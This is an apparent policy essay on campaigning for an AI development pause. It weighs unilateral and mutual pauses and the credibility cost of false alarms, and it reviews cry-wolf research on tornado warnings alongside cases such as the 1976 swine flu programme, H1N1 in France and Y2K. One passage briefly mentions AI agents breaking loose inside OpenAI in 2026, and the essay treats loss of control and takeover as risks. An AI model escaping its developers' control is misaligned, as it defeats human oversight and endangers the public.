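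Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied on 3 November, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capability research too. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and offers to adapt the definition as others join. Its staff move to safety research and products instead of losing their jobs. If the pause does not lead others to stop, the company resumes training.

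Alexander has complained of similar treatment himself. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter of a pause keeps proposing that America and China pause together, while the opponent keeps attacking a pause by America alone.

Alexander also believed that getting companies to promise "we will stop if you stop" was strictly easier than getting one to stop outright. Irving disagrees, because such a promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, which companies seldom do. Conditional demands generally have this weakness. Irving's plan partly shares it, since the company must eventually decide whether others have followed, but by then the pause is already in force.

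Their disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. He accepts that the companies might fail to arrange it. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander is right to want a fallback, but that many actions help both plans.

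An early pause could still use up a lead that would be more useful later, though how much this matters depends on the size of the lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month when it needs to use it. If so, Alexander's fallback is weak, and a short pause in 2027 gives up little that would have lasted. If timelines are short, Irving's version has the advantage of needing no new law. If they are long, it ends after some months unless others join, though rivals may then cite it as proof that pauses don't work.

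### Allies with other worries

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of American adults, including majorities in every party and age group, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly (cited in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). Few of these people are mainly afraid of extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll, and that a San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that large protests will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and that Congress will write its laws for whichever groups turn up.

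The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement built this way will drop existential risk from its demands. He thinks the field's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. Spokespeople for a mass movement are also hard to control. For example, the Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, within weeks of hiring him, after clips surfaced in which he talked about burning down AI labs. He later said he regretted the language.

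A law that protects children from chatbots illustrates Leicht's worry about the demands, because it does nothing about a model that a company uses only for its own research. If AI comes early, a coalition could win that law and leave the main danger untouched. The coalition would still have a reason to exist if AI comes late, but parents who have won their law may stop campaigning. Transformer's evidence comes from polls and interviews, which can't show whether such allies would later support a halt.

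The group can improve its chances by choosing demands that serve both purposes. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also address mass unemployment and misuse, so people who don't fear a takeover may still support a halt. A union worried about layoffs has its own reasons to want audits and notice of upcoming deployments. The inspectors who enforce those rules would also look for dangerous capabilities.

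### Whether modest requests are enough

The simple model gives a rough idea of how weak a request can be and still beat an alarm. Suppose the request achieves a share s of what the alarm would achieve if AI comes early, and costs no credibility. With equal stakes, it is worth ps + (1 − p), compared with p + (1 − p)R for the alarm. The request is better when:

s > 1 − (1 − R)(1 − p)/p

If p is 30%, s must exceed 65% for the request to beat the alarm when credibility recovers by 2040, but any request beats the alarm if credibility never recovers. If p is 50%, s must exceed 85% if credibility recovers by 2040 and 40% if it never does. If p is 65%, the top of the AI Futures Project's November range, those thresholds rise to 92% and 68%.

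For example, if we measure success in months of delay, an alarm with a 5% chance of winning a five-year pause is worth three months on average. A waiting period that would delay AI by two months and has a 50% chance of becoming law is worth one month, so s is about a third. At p = 30%, the group should then prefer the waiting period if lost credibility never returns, and the alarm if it does. At p = 50%, the group should prefer the alarm in both cases.

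That result changes if the request also helps in the long world. If the rules make the group 10% more effective in 2040, the threshold at even odds with no recovery drops from 40% to 30%, and the waiting period passes it. Lifland still thinks Amodei's proposals fall far short. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, resuming slowly only if the talks fail.

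| Request | AI arrives within about three years | AI arrives in ten or more years | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and incident reporting | Congress learns of dangerous events weeks or months sooner, but nothing slows down | Regulators gain a long record of failures | Reports become routine, and definitions fall behind the technology |
| Conditional commitments | A well-chosen trigger takes effect almost at once, though a 60–90 day wait buys only months | They cost little until AI reaches the trigger | Better algorithms loosen compute limits, and companies dispute capability tests |
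| Capacity to halt | Very valuable if inspections are ready, but replacing chips takes too long | Governments have time to build and test it | Chips spread, and new training methods evade inspection |
| Coalitions on present harms | They bring votes quickly, mostly for laws that miss AI used inside companies | Continuing harms keep allies involved | Allies leave once they win their own law |

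## What false alarms do to trust in disaster warnings

Nobody has measured how much credibility AI advocates lose after a false alarm or how fast they regain it, and the break-even formula requires both numbers. Weather and evacuation warnings are the best substitute because forecasters issue them often, each one covers a stated place and time, and officials later record whether the event happened. *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* (Sutter and Simmons, 2010) reports that the US National Weather Service issued about 3,500 tornado warnings a year between 1996 and 2004, each lasting 41 minutes on average, so people usually find out within the hour whether a warning was right. A legislator who hears in 2027 that AI may escape control by 2029 has to wait two years, and people may still disagree then about whether it did.

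The Weather Service scores itself partly by its false alarm ratio, the share of its warnings that are false alarms. A tornado warning counts as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) puts the national ratio at 74% over five years. New radar in the 1990s had lowered it only from 79% to 76%. If false alarms made Americans ignore later warnings, as they do the villagers in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, hardly anyone would still take shelter.

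### What people do after tornado and hurricane warnings

The most worrying evidence comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared casualties from American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. When the local ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), expected deaths were 12–29% higher and injuries 14–32% higher, with other factors held constant. The effect appeared whichever areas and periods Simmons and Sutter used to calculate the ratio. They also found that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by warning more or less readily, because the benefit of catching more tornadoes was about as large as the harm from the extra false alarms.

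These effects are large, but the deaths are concentrated in very few storms. Of the almost 21,000 tornadoes in Sutter and Simmons's records for those years, only 347 killed anyone. Death records also can't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of counties that had had a tornado or a tornado warning within about the past month. The calls covered 17 events. The researchers compared what people said they had done with their county's false alarm ratio over three years. Where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering, as opposed to doing nothing, were about 39% lower. For example, if half of the people in one county would shelter and half would do nothing, about 38% would shelter in a county with a ratio ten points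 higher.

Trainor and colleagues called this the first direct evidence that false alarms change what people do, but urged significant caution about it. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach gave an interview. Most of the 17 events were real tornadoes, so many interviewees had just seen a warning come true.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such pattern. It used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur, and matched each person's postcode to five years of county warning records. Neither the county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

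Studies of hurricanes mostly agree with Lim's group. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied responses to repeated evacuation orders, and Trainor and colleagues list that study among those that found no cry-wolf effect. Residents seemed less bothered by earlier false alarms than by orders that did not account for their own situation. Baker (1991) found that most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would leave again in a future emergency. Evacuating for a hurricane is a much greater burden on a family than spending half an hour in a basement, so these findings are evidence against the idea that people forgive false alarms only when the burden is small.

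### False alarms in the laboratory

Surveys compare people from different places, and a county with many false alarms may differ from its neighbours in other ways that affect how people respond. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding who receives the false alarms, as the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did in the work behind his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He threatened volunteers with painful electric shocks and then cancelled the shocks. Each cancelled threat made the warnings less believable, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. But the volunteers could not protect themselves and had nothing to decide, so the experiments measured fear and belief more than action.

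In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 388 student volunteers managed the roads of an imaginary town for 60 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. A computer advised most of them, recommending salt at a 10% chance of freezing for some students and at 20%, 30% or 40% for others. At the 10% threshold, it raised 38 false alarms, which made up 68% of its warnings. At the 40% threshold, it raised only eight, or 53%, but missed more of the freezing nights.

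Students who received 38 false alarms rated their trust at 2.33 on a scale from 1 (no trust) to 6, while those who received eight rated it at 2.76. Measured from the bottom of the scale, that is about a quarter less trust. Students complied least with the adviser setting that raised the fewest false alarms, even though they trusted it most, and complied most with the two middle settings.

The experiment also compared two remedies: raising the threshold for a warning, as Roulston and Smith had suggested, and stating the probability. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made false alarms a little rarer but changed neither compliance nor the quality of decisions. Keeping it at 20% and adding the chance of freezing to the advice improved both. The Washington group sees this as a reason to state a probability rather than wait until the danger looks more certain.

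Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran a similar test online with members of the British public. Participants could pay for protection against extreme weather in each of ten seasons. For the first nine, the experimenters randomly assigned them forecasts that were accurate, prone to false alarms, or prone to missing extreme seasons. By design, about 57% of warnings would be false in the false-alarm group, compared with 28% in the accurate group. Everyone received an accurate forecast for the tenth season.

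People who had experienced more false alarms offered less for protection when they received a warning. But the stated risk had a much larger effect, and people paid more when it was higher, even after a run of false alarms. Those who had experienced disasters that came without a warning paid more whether or not they were warned.

### Why the findings conflict

Part of the conflict is over whether to count actual false alarms or the ones people perceive. Few people know their local false alarm ratio. In Trainor's survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of their counties had ratios above 50%. In Lim's survey, the average guess was 39%, while the actual county ratios averaged about 87%, and people's guesses were unrelated to the actual ratios. People who trusted their local forecasters also thought false alarms were rarer, so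 their guesses partly reflect that trust.

Yet in Trainor's survey, the actual false alarm ratio predicted behaviour and the perceived ratio did not. People may learn from experience to ignore a siren without being able to say how often it has been wrong, or counties with high ratios may differ in ways the survey didn't record. Findings on the perceived ratio also conflict across studies. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) found that people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to seek shelter, while Lim and colleagues found them more likely to act.

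The two main surveys disagree by more than chance would easily explain. Based on rough margins of error calculated from the published results, each ten-point rise in the false-alarm ratio was associated with a 6–29% fall in the odds of acting in Trainor's survey, and with anything from a 6% fall to a 15% rise in Lim's. One difference is that false-alarm records varied less among Lim's counties. About 30% of the participants lived where every tornado warning in five years had been false. Lim's participants were also recalling a past tornado, while Trainor's were describing one from the previous few weeks.

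Studies of intentions can give a more optimistic picture than studies of behaviour. In Lim's surveys, 58% of people said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. Relief increased more than any other emotion when a warning proved false.

Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a dam in Washington state, shows why such answers need checking. In July 2020 a siren and a loudspeaker message warned residents that the dam had failed, and cars jammed the roads out of town. The alarm was false, and seven more false alarms followed in under four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident who had expected to die in 2020 said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. However, the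 director of the local senior centre said the false alarms had left the centre better prepared. This evidence comes from one town and a few people's recollections, but it is the clearest case here of a community that stopped responding.

Officials and the public also define false alarms differently. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, or shortly after the warning expires, officials count the warning as false, but someone who saw the funnel may think the forecaster did well. When Trainor's interviewers asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning with no good reason behind it, and some of them spoke of being lied to. About 7% thought of siren tests or equipment faults. A ratio that treats near misses and baseless warnings alike will be a poor guide to how much trust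 a forecaster has lost.

### How fast trust returns

Hardly anyone has measured how fast trust recovers after a false alarm. Trainor and colleagues could not answer how long a false alarm affects perception and action, and called for research that compares people before and after warnings. Eight years later, Hembach-Stunden and colleagues wrote that few researchers had explored how the effects of false alarms change over time. None of the tornado studies above followed the same people from one false alarm to later warnings.

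The tornado studies don't establish how long people remember false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes Simmons and Sutter's 2009 finding that a higher "local, recent" false-alarm ratio raised deaths and injuries. Trainor's survey found an effect using three years of records, and Lim's found none using five. Forgetting within five years could explain the difference, but a county with many false alarms this year probably had many three years ago, so a three-year average may predict behaviour even if people remember only last month. To measure forgetting, researchers would need places where the ratio changed sharply and several years of data on how residents responded afterwards.

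The closest thing to a measurement of how trust recovers comes from an earlier version of the road-salting game. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had students manage the roads for 120 nights. Some saw 60 poor temperature forecasts followed by 60 whose average error was half as large, and others saw them in the reverse order. On a five-point scale, students who started with the poor forecasts rated their trust in them at 2.02 on average, then rated their trust in the better ones at 2.36. Students who saw the better forecasts first rated their trust in them at 2.86. Sixty nights of better forecasts therefore closed only about two-fifths of the gap between 2.02 and 2.86.

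That figure is fragile. The poor forecasts included missed freezes as well as false alarms, and many players ran out of virtual money before the end, which may have made them less willing to trust any forecast. The players also had only one sitting to regain trust, while a congressional committee would have years, new members and other concerns. Still, the result suggests that a good record after a bad one earns less trust than the same record would have earned from the start.

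Explaining a false alarm may help trust recover, though the evidence is thin. Brenda Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London, advises agencies to tell people why a warning failed, because people who understand the reason usually respond just as well the next time, but it gives no figures. Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin (2001) found that drivers tolerated false alarms from a car's warning system better when they could recognise the cause.

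Explaining false alarms in general terms beforehand seems to help less. In another version of the salting game, most of the 169 students received the computer's advice, and some also read an explanation of why it would often recommend salt on nights that stayed above freezing. Those who read the explanation trusted the advice no more than those who received the advice alone, and made no better decisions. An advocacy group would be giving Congress the same kind of explanation if it said in 2027 that a sensible warning will often turn out to be false.

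People can also react in opposite ways to the same well-explained mistake. In January 2018, a state agency accidentally told everyone in Hawaii that a ballistic missile was coming and took 38 minutes to correct the message. In a later survey, described by Nautilus, at least one person said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time.

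### From tornadoes to AI

A tornado warning sends a family to the basement for perhaps half an hour. Sutter and Simmons valued the time Americans spend under tornado warnings at about $3 billion a year, more than the property damage tornadoes cause, but each family gives up little and no industry loses money. An emergency halt to AI development would cost companies billions and could delay useful medicines, so a halt that later looked unnecessary would probably provoke far more anger than a false tornado warning. If Congress ignored the alarm, though, it would lose little more than the time spent hearing it. A false alarm may therefore harm the Washington group less if nobody acted on it.

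The Weather Service can also point to successes. About a quarter of its tornado warnings come true, so an American who has sheltered for nothing three times may well hear of a fourth warning that saved lives. An AI group that warns of a takeover may have no confirmed success until it is too late to benefit from one, and a single failed prediction could be most of what a legislator knows about the group. But Mackie notes that people respond differently to one false alarm than to a series, and the group may raise only one.

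People can usually agree on whether a tornado came, but they may not agree on whether a predicted AI danger did. When AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in 2026 and no catastrophe followed, one legislator could see a near miss that proved the warnings right, and another could see a danger that turned out to be manageable. This disagreement may reduce the trust that an advocacy group loses, because the group can argue that its warning was partly correct. It may also make the loss last longer, because opponents can keep the argument going.

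Warnings can also come too early. Sutter and Simmons found that, compared with no warning, deaths were 51% lower when a tornado warning came six to ten minutes ahead, but 57% higher when it came 16 to 20 minutes ahead. People may decide that a warning is false if nothing happens soon, and leave shelter just before the tornado arrives. Injuries fell at every lead time, however, which makes the finding about deaths puzzling. If that explanation is right, AI warnings are especially vulnerable to this problem, because people could stop believing them years before the period they cover has ended.

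The simple model assumed that a false alarm initially destroys 60% of a group's credibility. Controlled studies of disaster warnings mostly found smaller losses. Survey results range from no loss in Lim's study to about a quarter fewer people sheltering in Trainor's, and trust fell by about a quarter in the salting game. These studies compare audiences that heard many false alarms with those that heard somewhat fewer. None compares one famous failure with a clean record, which is the comparison the group needs, so a 60% loss is still possible. Recovery could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to nearly complete, and the laboratory figure of two-fifths is only one point in that range.

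With equal stakes, and if silence achieves nothing when AI comes early, these losses give the following break-even probabilities for an alarm:

| Initial loss of credibility | Closest evidence | Threshold if none of it returns | Threshold if two-fifths returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Protective action of any kind in Trainor's survey, for a ratio ten points higher | 9% | 6% |
| 25% | Sheltering in the same survey, and trust after 38 false alarms instead of eight | 20% | 13% |
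| 60% | No controlled study, though Carnation suggests it can happen | 37.5% | 26% |

Kokotajlo's March forecast of a 28% chance of top-expert-level AI by January 2029 passes every threshold except the one for a 60% loss of credibility that never recovers. Ord's chance of about 10% within three years passes only those in the top row. If a missed AI deadline reduces credibility by about 25%, as false tornado warnings do, the speed of recovery matters much less than it did in the original example. Even if none of the lost credibility returned, a 20% chance of early AI would justify the alarm. The five-year half-life in that example is still a guess, because none of these studies measured recovery in years.

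## What happened after public alarms that seemed to fail

Official inquiries have examined the effects of some much larger alarms. Four cases resemble AI warnings more closely than a siren does: the American swine flu programme of 1976, the 2009 flu pandemic in France, the year 2000 computer problem, and the forecasts of ecological collapse that began in the late 1960s. In each case, people demanded costly action against a disaster that did not arrive on the scale they described. The damage seems to have differed greatly between the people who gave the warnings, the institutions behind them and the causes they promoted.

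### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died during a flu outbreak. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had caught swine flu. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had been infected, but searches elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad found no similar spread.

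*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review commissioned by the next health secretary, shows how the forecast became more certain over five days. On 10 March 1976, most of the CDC's expert advisers thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2% and 20%, but they didn't share their estimates. On 13 March, the CDC's director, David Sencer, completed a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the next winter and proposed vaccinating all 213 million Americans. On 15 March, the health secretary told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Some of the advisers may have meant their odds to apply separately to the virus spreading and to its being severe. Multiplying them would put the chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 25.

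One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them stop and store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage, because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travellers could spread flu across the country faster than that. Officials also imagined the scandal if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. But the staff saw a risk in going ahead too, and one recalled expecting people to accuse the CDC of "crying wolf" if no pandemic came.

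President Ford announced the programme that March, and clinics vaccinated more than 40 million people in the autumn, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The pandemic never came, and doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. The risk was only about 1 in 105,000, but with no epidemic to justify it, the government suspended the programme in December.

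Sencer lost his job within two months. The new administration thought that he had run the CDC for too long and that swine flu had made him less effective. The news leaked while he was presenting evidence at a televised meeting. He later became New York City's health commissioner. In 2006, he and Millar offered their experience to a new generation of pandemic planners in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, and in *Swine-Origin Influenza* he describes being involved in the response to the 2009 pandemic. His profession evidently still valued his advice, but 35 years after the programme, his obituary was headlined *Official known for '76 swine flu fiasco has died* (Stobbe, 2011).

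The CDC's own loss is harder to measure. *Reflections*, the closing chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's review, predicted that the agency would have less influence "for some years", and that people would accuse it of crying wolf when it proposed new kinds of preventive medicine. A television science reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists regarded as above suspicion. Its reputation with the public had recovered by 2003 at the latest, when Gallup found that 66% of Americans rated its work excellent or good, the best result of eight agencies. It came top again, with 61%, in Gallup's *CDC Tops Agency Ratings; Federal Reserve Board Lowest* in July 2009. The recovery therefore took at most 27 years, but it may have taken far less.

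Other events can damage trust in an institution at least as badly as a false alarm, so it is risky to blame false alarms for every decline. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026) found that trust in the CDC's health recommendations had fallen from 77% to 50% in about a year, after changes to the federal health leadership. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* repeats a common view that the 1976 programme had lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccines. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the people running medicine did fall from a peak of 61% in 1976 to 38% in 2021, but many other causes could have contributed over those 45 years, and another poll had already recorded a steep fall between 1966 and 1973.

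Flu vaccination, the cause Sencer had promoted, recovered much faster than he did. Late in January 1977 an ordinary strain of flu broke out in a Miami nursing home, and the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release vaccine for people at high risk. He held the discussion in public, with television cameras in the room, then released the vaccine. A *New York Times* writer who had published an article called "Swine Flu Fiasco" in December wrote an editorial approving the decision.

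The failure may even have improved preparation. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, planning before 1976 mostly began after someone detected a new virus. But in autumn 1977, CDC staff started planning for the next pandemic before it appeared. By February 1978, the president was asking Congress for $15 million to start a regular federal flu vaccination programme for people at high risk.

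Congress was less forgiving. Some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a programme "from the same folks who brought us swine flu", and no bill had left committee when the review went to press, partly because of a dispute over legal liability. The Washington group's main audience is Congress, so the most relevant detail in the case for them is that legislators were still using the old alarm against a much more modest request more than a year after the vaccinations stopped.

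Neustadt and Fineberg thought the CDC could have kept more of its credibility by making vaccine at once but starting mass vaccination only after a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. Officials in some sceptical states said they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of such an outbreak. This plan would have been a conditional demand of the kind some AI campaigners now favour. Its weakness, which Sencer's staff identified, is that two months may be too long if the disease is already spreading.

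### France and the 2009 pandemic

In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 flu virus. According to a later hearing at the Assemblée nationale, French officials thought it very likely that a first wave would arrive before the end of the year. It did, but the pandemic did far less harm than they had prepared for. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, according to an Assemblée nationale report, enough to give 47 million people two doses each. Its vaccination rate was then among the lowest in Europe.

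Critics blamed the WHO as well as the French government. Two Canadian doctors, quoted by Inside Story, complained that the organisation had dropped the requirement of severe disease from its definition of a pandemic. The alarm was therefore accurate under the official definition but false to anyone who took "pandemic" to mean mass death. An advocate who uses a term such as "loss of control" in a technical sense could likewise be accused of raising a false alarm.

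In France most of the ridicule fell on the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot. Both chambers of parliament held inquiries, and the police questioned senior officials after a complaint from the national auditors, though nothing came of it. Bachelot left the health ministry in November 2010 and politics in 2012. When deputies questioned her again in July 2020, France had just run short of masks during the first wave of COVID-19. In the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot* (2020), she corrects the figure for the masks she had left behind from 1.7 billion to 2.2 billion. Within a week of the hearing she returned to government as culture minister. Her reputation recovered only after ten years and a much worse pandemic.

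Many people in France believe that the mockery of 2009 and 2010 left the country unprepared in 2020. Didier Houssin, director general of health during the H1N1 pandemic, told deputies that the criticism had played a major role in weakening France's preparations. Bachelot said she could understand why some of her successors might have been more afraid of doing too much than of doing too little. Both had been targets of that criticism, so they had a reason to favour this explanation. Xavier Bertrand, who succeeded Bachelot, is a better witness because his account reflects less well on his own time in office. He recalled a feeling after H1N1 that the government had overspent and should economise.

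A French Sénat inquiry found that the national stock of FFP2 masks, which protect the wearer, fell from 700 million in 2010 to 380 million in 2013 and 700,000 in 2016 because the government stopped replacing expired ones. The timing fits the idea that ministers had become afraid of overspending. But hospitals and other users had returned 132 million of the 180 million FFP2 masks distributed during the 2009 pandemic, which suggested that France needed fewer.

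Officials later justified the decline by citing expert advice from 2011, which narrowed the recommended use of these masks, and guidance from 2013, which made employers responsible for protecting their staff. The Sénat replied that the experts had recommended keeping a national stock and that the guidance did not require the state to abandon it. It suspected that the real motive was to save money. Even if that is right, the government could have wanted to save money without having been embarrassed by a false alarm.

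France's surgical masks fit the story less well. The country had 796 million of them in 2009 and still had 714 million at the end of 2017, long after the mockery had died down. The stock collapsed in 2018, when the authorities concluded from laboratory tests that 613 million old masks did not meet current standards. A new European standard had made the tests necessary four years earlier, but they were delayed, partly because the agency was moving its supplies to a central warehouse. The health ministry then failed to rebuild the stock.

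Terrorism also took up much of the government's attention from 2015, and the head of the public health agency told the Assemblée nationale that the agency had lost 20% of its staff. France had continued to prepare for a while after the scandal. It revised its pandemic plan in 2011 and held another exercise in 2013, but then held no more flu exercises before COVID-19. Marisol Touraine, the health minister from 2012 to 2017, told the Assemblée nationale that her government had not changed its policy on masks and had wanted to keep large reserves.

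The scandal could still have contributed to all of these failures. A minister who remembers what happened to Bachelot may not ask why a test of old masks is taking four years, or may hesitate to spend money on new ones. But a minister with a tight budget and a terrorist threat might do the same. The backlash probably weakened preparation somewhat, but nobody can say by how much without comparing France with similar countries that had no such scandal.

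If the backlash did matter, the break-even formula would miss some of the damage, because it only counts whether people believe the same group's next warning. According to Houssin and Bachelot, other officials became more cautious about preparing at all after they saw what happened to the people who prepared too much.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computers stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers knew exactly when this would happen but not how much would break. Predictions ranged from billing errors to failed power grids, plane crashes and accidental missile launches. Programmers had worked on the fault for years before most of the public heard of it, and governments and companies spent billions on repairs. A United Nations centre tracked each country's progress, and the United States and Russia worked together to prevent false missile warnings. On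 1 January 2000 almost everything worked, and many people decided there had never been a serious danger.

The fault was real. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward, watch a program fail, then repair it and test it again. It is much less clear how bad the failures would have been without the repairs. Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy that had prepared less and also had little trouble. Defenders replied that those countries depended less on old computers and benefited from repairs that software suppliers had made for everyone. Both sides can be partly right if repairs to critical systems prevented serious harm and some of the other spending was wasted.

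Y2K, an apparent false alarm, did little lasting damage. No official came to symbolize it, as Sencer and Bachelot had come to symbolize earlier and later alarms, and the repaired systems kept working whether or not people thought the repairs had been necessary. "Y2K" became a standard joke about exaggerated fears of technology, and journalists still mention it when new warnings appear. But the programmers didn't need to persuade people again, because their problem ended once the date passed.

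If the Washington group won a pause in AI development, it would be in a harder position, because it would have to defend the pause every year while nothing visibly went wrong. The programmers at least had records of programs failing in tests. An AI group would need similar evidence, such as published results showing dangerous behaviour in the systems that the pause had kept out of use.

### Forecasts of ecological collapse

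In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and that it was too late to prevent this. There were terrible famines in that decade, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted, and world food production grew faster than the population, largely because of new varieties of wheat and rice. Plant breeders had begun that work long before his book appeared, so his warning was not what averted the disaster.

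Ehrlich's reputation differed between economists and ecologists. In 1980 he accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon about whether five metals would become more expensive over the next decade. All five became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich paid up in 1990. Economists still cite the bet as proof that he was wrong about scarcity. But also in 1990, he shared the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest honours in ecology. The Washington group could likewise keep the respect of AI researchers but be ridiculed in Congress.

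*The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book whose fate Ó hÉigeartaigh feared AI warnings would share, was much more careful. It used a computer model to argue that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, or by 2072. But it also included a table showing how soon known reserves of various materials would run out if use kept growing and nobody found more, and several of the dates were before 2000. Critics treated these illustrations as predictions, and many people came to believe that the book had forecast collapse by the end of the twentieth century. Because opponents could quote a shorter date from the same book, its long time range and explicit conditions did not protect it.

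Later forecasters often repeated Ehrlich's mistake. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck, of Carnegie Mellon University, collected 79 predictions of climate-caused apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed and all 48 had been wrong, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). Fischbeck complained that many of the predictions included no uncertainty about the date.

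This record is strong evidence against people who claimed to be sure, but weaker evidence against people who warned of a small risk. If each of the 48 predictions had an independent 2% chance of coming true, all of them would fail 38% of the time. At 6% each, they would all fail about 5% of the time. Many of the predictions drew on the same ideas, so they were not independent, and their failure is even weaker evidence than 48 separate tests would provide. Any such count is also limited because apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure", as Rode and Fischbeck (2021) write in *Apocalypse now?*, since nobody would be left to count a prediction of human extinction that came true.

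Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than others did. The public therefore mostly encountered confident predictions. In the experiments on numerical ranges, admitting uncertainty reduced trust in a source only slightly. Rode and Fischbeck's finding suggests that it may instead reduce the attention a forecast gets, although scientists' forecasts may have spread less for other reasons, such as being duller or harder to read.

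They advise making smaller predictions over shorter periods, so that people can check them and learn how far to trust the forecaster. An AI group could do this by predicting, say, which tasks the best models will complete within a year. A committee in 2028 would then have something to judge besides the absence of a catastrophe, though this would help only if the group's predictions were good.

### Do causes survive their failed predictions?

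Some people who doubt the cry-wolf effect point out that the public still worries about nuclear war and climate change, even though activists have warned about them for decades and the worst has not happened. This counts against the idea that one failed prediction can destroy a cause. In 1960 the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow said that nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years, by accident or design. He was wrong, but hardly anyone now holds his mistake against campaigners for disarmament.

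Concern about nuclear war has fluctuated, though. In the United States it was high around 1960 and faded after the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. It surged in the early 1980s, when up to a million people marched in New York, and faded again when the Cold War ended. Concern rose and fell with tension between the superpowers. Most campaigners also described a standing danger without naming a year, so there was seldom a date on which they could be proved wrong.

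Climate campaigners had a different advantage, because climate scientists had made many modest predictions alongside the failed predictions of apocalypse, and the world has warmed roughly as the modest ones said. People who heard an exaggerated claim in 1990 could still see the problem getting worse. Researchers can therefore still argue openly for studying the most extreme outcomes, as Davidson and Kemp do in *Climate catastrophe*. Rode and Fischbeck counted forecasts but did not measure how audiences reacted to them, so whether the exaggerated claims slowed climate policy is unknown.

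The campaign against population growth, which had neither advantage, did much worse. Ehrlich gave a date for the famine he predicted, and birth rates fell in most of the world. Forced sterilisation in India in the 1970s also tainted the movement, and may have hurt it more than any forecast. By the 1990s, most governments and aid agencies had stopped treating population control as an emergency. Causes can therefore lose their standing, which is easy to overlook if the only examples are movements that still exist.

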